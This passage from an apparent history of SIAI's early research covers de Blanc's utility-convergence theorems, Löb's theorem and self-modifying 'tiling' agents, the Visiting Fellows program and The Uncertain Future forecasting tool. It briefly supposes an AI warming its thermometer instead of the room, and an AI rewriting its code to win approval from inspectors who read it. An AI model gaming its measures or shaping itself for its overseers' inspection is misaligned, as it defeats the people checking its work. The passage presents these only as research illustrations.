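Readers on Less Wrong were interested but doubtful. In the discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one of them thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". The display case supports this view, because improving the search would not help there. Another reader asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if you exchange the two sets of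 probabilities (from 0.51 to 0.37 for the coin above). This matters less because his total stays the same if you exchange the old and new models, but he gave no reason for preferring this measure to others.

### Goals without an upper limit

Each new utility is an average of old ones, so nothing in the new model can be worth more than the best state in the old model. This is a drawback if the AI discovers something better than its programmers had imagined. But it also keeps utility within fixed limits, and de Blanc had earlier found a good reason to want such limits.

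To calculate the expected utility of an action, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses about the world, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an action has utility 1 under the first hypothesis, 2 under the second, 3 under the third and so on, the sum converges to 2. But if the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every term equals 1 and the sum grows without limit. If the utilities also alternate between negative and positive, the running total goes −1, 0, −1, 0 and never settles. An agent that gets such sums for all its actions cannot choose between them.

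It might seem that a utility function that grows slowly enough would avoid the trouble. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that it would not, at least for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis. In his setting the environment takes in a whole number and returns another, and the agent has tried finitely many inputs. He made three assumptions:

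1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far.
2. These probabilities never fall below some positive computable function of the rule's position in a list of all programs.
3. Utility depends on the number that comes back, and its size (ignoring the sign) is at least that of some computable function with no upper limit.

The expected utility of any untried input then fails to converge. To prove this, de Blanc defined B(j) as the largest number that any of the first j programs in the list returns for that input. Short programs can produce enormous numbers, so B(j) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each j, he then built a hypothesis that fits all the results so far but predicts an outcome whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). By the second assumption, the probability of this hypothesis can shrink only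 at a computable rate. B(j) outgrows that rate infinitely often, so infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge. A computable utility function therefore works for such an agent only if it is bounded, in which case the sum always converges.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes forever and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If that utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined.

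For the agents in de Blanc's theorems, infinitely many unlikely hypotheses have the kind of influence that SIAI's staff objected to in Pascal's mugging.

De Blanc saw four ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, have an uncomputable utility function, care about something other than its perceptions, or have a bounded utility function, which he thought might be the simplest option. But an agent with a bounded utility function that was already close to its maximum would see little difference between saving a million more people and saving a billion. The 2009 theorem doesn't cover goals about the world itself, though de Blanc suspected that a similar argument might apply to some of them. These are also the goals that lead to ontological crises.

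### Can an AI trust its own proofs?

Few public records of Herreshoff's work with Yudkowsky appeared before 2012. In the essay about their first meeting, now on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asked him how an AI might work out the laws of a Rubik's Cube. Herreshoff answered that it would need "complexity", and Yudkowsky objected that the word explained nothing. In their later work they said "magic" whenever they reached a step they didn't understand, to remind themselves that the problem was still open. The essay, published in August 2007, looks back on their year of work together, so most of that year was probably over by then.

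In August 2008 Yudkowsky published *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which he and a collaborator had drawn to see the proof at a glance. The theorem, by the logician Martin Löb, concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could therefore prove that 1 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that this might be an issue for self-modifying AIs.

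An AI might act only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. If it considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule, it cannot check all the new version's future actions in advance, because a cleverer successor will think of things that it has not. It therefore has to prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true. But the successor uses the same proof system, and by Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about itself could prove everything, including falsehoods. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

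SIAI's staff described this problem as their top theoretical priority in February 2011, and Yudkowsky spoke about it at the Singularity Summit that October. A Less Wrong post on the talk, *AI reflection problem*, explained the problem but didn't solve it. One commenter guessed that "Eliezer and Marcello" might have a solution and be keeping it quiet. Another doubted this because Yudkowsky kept telling people how important the problem was. The second commenter was probably right, given what the pair published later.

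The same discussion included a proposal to avoid the problem. A program that never changed itself would search for improvements to a second program, which would do all the acting. The first program could find many improvements without proving that its own reasoning was reliable. But the second program might damage the computer that the first was running on, and to guard against this the first program would have to reason about itself after all.

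### Work after 2011

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published their results in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, credits the research to the two of them and says that workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 refined it, the first of which included Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. They may have done some of the research earlier. An agent "tiles" if it will approve successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The two researchers found technical ways around Löb's theorem for agents that reason by logic, but they had only a very crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities and no solution for agents with limited computing power.

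According to the announcement, they wanted proofs because the risks add up if each self-modification carries a separate risk of ruining the AI's goals. With a 0.1% risk each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 modifications is about 63%. Testing can make each risk small, but a proof from true axioms stays valid however many modifications follow.

One commenter on the announcement argued that there were so many possible AI designs, perhaps 10 billion, that research on one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a simple formal model at least let people state exactly what it could not do. He compared it to chess, saying that someone who cannot explain how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not understand the game well enough to write a practical program. So far the commenter has been right about the design, since today's language models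 change through training and do not prove anything about their successors, but whether their goals will last is still just as important.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that agents reasoning from the standard axioms of set theory cannot justify even obviously correct changes to themselves. If they may assume more about their own reliability, they can justify terrible decisions. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, no matter when. It trusts its successor to make sure this happens, so it leaves the button for tomorrow. Each successor reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses it.

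Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid this problem, because Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that are never completely certain. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched results for agents that maximize expected utility. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, before it has observed anything. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without it. If only outward behavior affects utility, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

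Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this, because a real agent cannot make all its decisions in advance. They proved a similar theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but they had to assume that its choices would fit together well. They called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent can trust itself.

Both theorems also require the world to be fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how its code works. This may not hold for real AI systems. For example, if inspectors can read an AI's code and will only let it run if they approve of it, the AI has a reason to rewrite itself even if the rewrite doesn't change its behavior.

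## What did the Visiting Fellows do, and what came of it?

SIAI wanted more papers than its small staff could write, so it looked for volunteers. A few interns had already spent the summer of 2008 at SIAI. Its call for the following summer required only that applicants be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. SIAI was still finding out who might come before committing to a program. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, recalled that 15 readers of Less Wrong ended up in a big house in Santa Clara, near San Francisco, with whiteboards and plenty of projects.

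That December, Salamon put out a year-round call for volunteers. SIAI would pay for their room and board, and airfare if needed, but nothing else. She wanted people with skills in mathematics, philosophy, academic writing, management, law, programming, or anything else SIAI might need. Being different from the typical Less Wrong reader also counted in an applicant's favor. She urged people who doubted they were good enough to apply anyway, because missing a capable person would hurt SIAI far more than reading one more application.

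The projects ranged from decision theory and academic papers on AI risk to planning a popular book, making videos and improving the Less Wrong wiki. One reader replied that a month without pay would be hard to manage. Another asked why SIAI was recruiting amateurs from a website instead of people from Google, Intel or IBM. Part of the reason was probably that SIAI offered free room and board for a summer, which suits a student better than an engineer with a mortgage.

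### Life as a fellow

Henrik Jonsson, a software developer from Sweden, used his vacation to spend five weeks there in 2009. He had worried that he wouldn't be talented enough to contribute, but he worked on the Singularity Summit's website, SIAI's forecasting tool and papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton. He also read a lot, played games and discussed strange decision theories. Some of the projects were unfinished when he left.

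Thomas Colthurst spent a month in 2010 at SIAI, which he called a "startup think-tank", and did whatever needed doing that day. He taught someone to program in C, proofread others' writing, and helped with the Summit and a National Science Foundation grant application. He also drafted a paper on Goodhart's law, an idea from economics. A central bank may notice that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, but the pattern can disappear once the bank tries to use it to create jobs. Colthurst argued that AIs face a similar problem, especially as they become more powerful. An AI that warms its thermometer instead of the room is an example.

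Another fellow, who stayed for two weeks, liked living among people who thought Less Wrong posts were worth writing, and expected the personal contacts to be useful later. According to this fellow, Yudkowsky was not involved in the program and probably didn't know about the visit. But Yudkowsky asked the fellows for help with his rationality book in 2010, and he broke his record for words written in a day while one of them kept him company.

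By February 2011, when Jasen Murray ran the program, it cost $15,000 a month, including some staff stipends. This was more than a third of SIAI's spending. The staff told Karnofsky that the program had almost paid for itself in donations. If so, its net cost was low even if it produced few papers, but some of those donors might have given anyway.

### The Uncertain Future

The best-documented joint project of staff and volunteers was The Uncertain Future, a web tool for forecasting when human-level AI might arrive. It was older than the fellows program. According to *Uncertain Future*, the Singularity Institute's note accompanying the code, Rayhawk and Salamon built most of the tool in the summer of 2008 with Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Rolf Nelson, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. Jonsson continued the work in 2009, and SIAI announced the release that December.

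Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* why they wanted such a tool. The best-known futurists each described a single future. Psychologists had found that people, including experts, become too confident in a story they can easily picture and neglect other possibilities. A story that depends on five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of coming true. The tool therefore asked users to estimate the probability of various answers to each part of the problem, and combined their estimates. Many users discovered that the future they had considered most likely had less than half of the total probability.

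The calculation began with AI that copies the human brain in software, which programmers might achieve without understanding how the brain works. As *A5 Math* explains, the tool multiplied three probabilities for each year up to 2070:

chance of brain-like AI = chance that AI is possible at all × chance that the hardware is sufficient × chance that people know enough about the brain

For the hardware, users estimated how much computing power the AI would need, how much money the best-funded project would have, and when computing power would stop getting cheaper. For example, if the AI needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, a project with $1 billion could afford the hardware once a dollar bought 10⁹ operations a second.

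The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* also includes AI that isn't brain-like. If brain-like AI has probability P and other AI has probability Q, the probability of at least one of them is P + Q − P × Q. Subtracting P × Q avoids double-counting the cases in which both exist.

The tool then accounted for technology that makes researchers more capable, such as selecting embryos for scientific ability. In *A9 Math* the world has 100,000 ordinary researchers. If 10,000 embryo-selected researchers join them, each doing the work of five, and other technologies make everyone 20% more productive, they do the work of 180,000 ordinary researchers. One calendar year then produces 1.8 years of research. Embryo selection takes a long time to help because the people selected start work at 20.

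Users also estimated the risk of a nuclear war or other disaster. *A8 Math* assumes that if the world is more prone to disaster than a user expects in 2010, it will still be so in 2070. The last step, in *A10 Math*, gives the chance that either AI or a disaster has occurred. An imaginary user's forecast for 2040 might look like this:

| Step | Calculation | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AI | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 27% |
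| Any AI, if other designs have a 20% chance | 0.27 + 0.20 − 0.27 × 0.20 | 42% |
| Any AI, if better researchers have done five extra years of research | The user's earlier figure for 2045 | 50% |
| AI or a disaster, if a disaster has a 10% chance | 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.10 | 55% |

In The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the builders told users that they wanted "the interesting parts of the future to come from you", but the model structure they had chosen also affected the answers. They admitted in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the tool wrongly treated a user's estimates as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rough copy of the brain is enough. If it is, people will have both the hardware and the knowledge by 2040, and if it isn't, they will have neither. The chance of having both by then is 50%, but the tool would multiply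 50% by 50% and give 25%.

The tool was also much cruder about AI that does not copy the brain. Users entered their own estimates of when such AI would arrive, so their answers about hardware had no effect on that part of the forecast. This is a serious gap in hindsight, because language models do not copy the brain and have needed enormous amounts of computing power. Users' views on whether human-level AI was possible had no effect there either, so someone certain that it was impossible would still get a chance above zero. The tool also treated a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with Sandberg's point that researchers have to wait for experimental results.

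The tool was probably more useful for finding out why people disagreed. Two users who expected AI decades apart could compare their answers and might learn that they agreed about hardware and differed only about brain research. But the tool supplied default answers, and its builders warned that people tend to adjust defaults too little, which would make users' views look more alike than they were.

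SIAI's collaborators released the code publicly in February 2011. Their announcement, *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), promised "rigorous, scientific forecasts", which was too strong because, although the arithmetic was rigorous, the forecasts were only as good as the users' guesses. Rayhawk and colleagues had more modestly called the project an early trial, and their paper gives no forecast of its own.

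### Papers written with fellows

János Kramár worked with Salamon and Rayhawk on the paper about whether intelligence has a simple design. Several of the other joint papers were about ethics, and two of these, each three pages long, went to a conference in Tokyo in October 2009. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) addressed researchers trying to make artificial agents safer, whose assumptions suited near-future machines but might fail for machines with human ability or more. The three wanted work on such machines to start early because the machines could have very large effects.

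Their other paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), is about the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. A programmer who wants a machine to follow this rule still has to decide what counts as best, such as whether a huge population with modest lives is better than a small, very happy one. Shulman and colleagues discussed many such choices on which people's intuitions conflict. They also compared a machine built to follow an ethical theory with a person who believes in it. A person usually has other feelings that prevent them from acting on the theory's worst implications, and a machine may not have them. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics would have to learn from moral psychology.

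Another possibility is to let the AI work out what people want. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) described a proposal Yudkowsky made in 2004. Programmers would build a system to discover what goals people would want the AI to have if they thought about the question carefully, instead of giving the AI an ethical theory. Tarleton compared this with other approaches and pointed out where it was still vague.

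The proposal avoids choosing a theory, but it requires an AI that understands people very well and already has the goal of doing what they would choose. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation, calls it too complicated for a first AI and suggests starting with one that has more limited tasks. People might also disagree no matter how carefully they thought. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but still disagree about the best pizza toppings.

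The group also took a paper on the economics of software minds to the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in 2010. It grew out of a plan to apply theories of endogenous growth, in which an economy produces the new technology that makes it grow. If software minds could do research and people could copy them cheaply, these theories might help economists estimate how much faster the economy would grow.

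### What happened to the Research Challenge

The economics paper was one of the projects that SIAI had offered to donors in its 2010 Research Challenge. When someone asked in 2011 what had become of the others, Shulman went through the list:

| Plan | Progress by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | Paper accepted by a conference that was then canceled; Shulman believed a related book chapter by Daniel Dewey had been accepted |
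| Whole brain emulation and AGI | Late; Shulman and Sandberg had given talks and submitted an article |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | Chapter submitted to an academic volume |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | First author never delivered; a second had not finished |
| Coherence of human goals | Paper presented at a 2010 conference on AGI |
| Software minds and economic growth | Conference paper presented; no journal article yet |
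| Web pages introducing AI risk | A version of the list of common questions and a page for academics existed |
| Grants for visitors | Spent |

Publication of two older papers was uncertain because a journal had canceled the special issue they were meant for. Shulman's list included no published journal articles from the Challenge.

He blamed the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take. SIAI had expected it to be easier to get skilled people to make progress on the papers, including through the fellows program. It had also reported its progress to donors poorly. But few donors had wanted to choose a project. Donors earmarked money for only two papers, and most of the rest went into SIAI's general funds.

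The delays were predictable, though the canceled conference and journal issue were bad luck. Fellows stayed for three months at most, less time than Muehlhauser thought it took to publish a paper. A fellow could write a draft, but staff would usually have to finish it, and SIAI had few staff. Shulman pointed out that other papers had gone ahead outside the Challenge, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom's on the ethics of AI and Shulman and Bostrom's on how evolution bears on the difficulty of building AI. Those authors were experienced and did not have to leave at the end of the summer.

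### Who worked on Friendly AI?

SIAI's central problem was how to build a Friendly AI, but for a time the fellows seem to have done little work on it. One former fellow wrote online that he had tried to interest the others in the problem, though he said he might not have pressed the point as hard as he remembered. He complained that the usual reaction was "we should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Eliezer". Another reader called this disturbing and asked why SIAI wasn't using the program to strengthen the research.

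The complaint was a response to news that things had changed. A current fellow had just written that some of the group were preparing a roadmap for Friendly AI and had lists of hundreds of problems. They wanted to work quietly until they knew who their audience was and what precautions were sensible. A reader thought it absurd to keep so many problems from people who might solve them. The fellow replied that the problems weren't secret, only half-formed, and that nobody yet knew which mattered. A third participant suggested that SIAI would be more credible if it told the public what the fellows were doing. This was good advice, since the institute was trying to convince people like Karnofsky.

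By February 2011 the fellows were trying to model friendliness formally and revising updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it made any observations. So they worked on SIAI's main theoretical questions, but only shortly before the program ended.

### After the fellows

Murray told Karnofsky that the program in its existing form would end in March 2011. A Rationality Bootcamp was to follow from the first week of June until mid-August. The bootcamp shifted the emphasis from research to training and took time away from research. Shulman mentioned that Salamon and Muehlhauser were working on the unfinished web pages when that summer's camps left them time.

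In 2011 SIAI also began appointing Research Associates, outside researchers who received no salary. It encouraged their work on Friendly AI in other ways, such as by paying for travel to conferences where they presented it. SIAI acknowledged that this support was not enough for anyone to do the research full time, but the support added almost nothing to the institute's costs. Unlike the fellows, the associates did not have to leave home or take unpaid time off, and they could keep working on a paper for as long as it took.

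In 2012, Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. After working on SIAI's staff, Shulman became an associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Herreshoff kept working with Yudkowsky on self-modifying AI.
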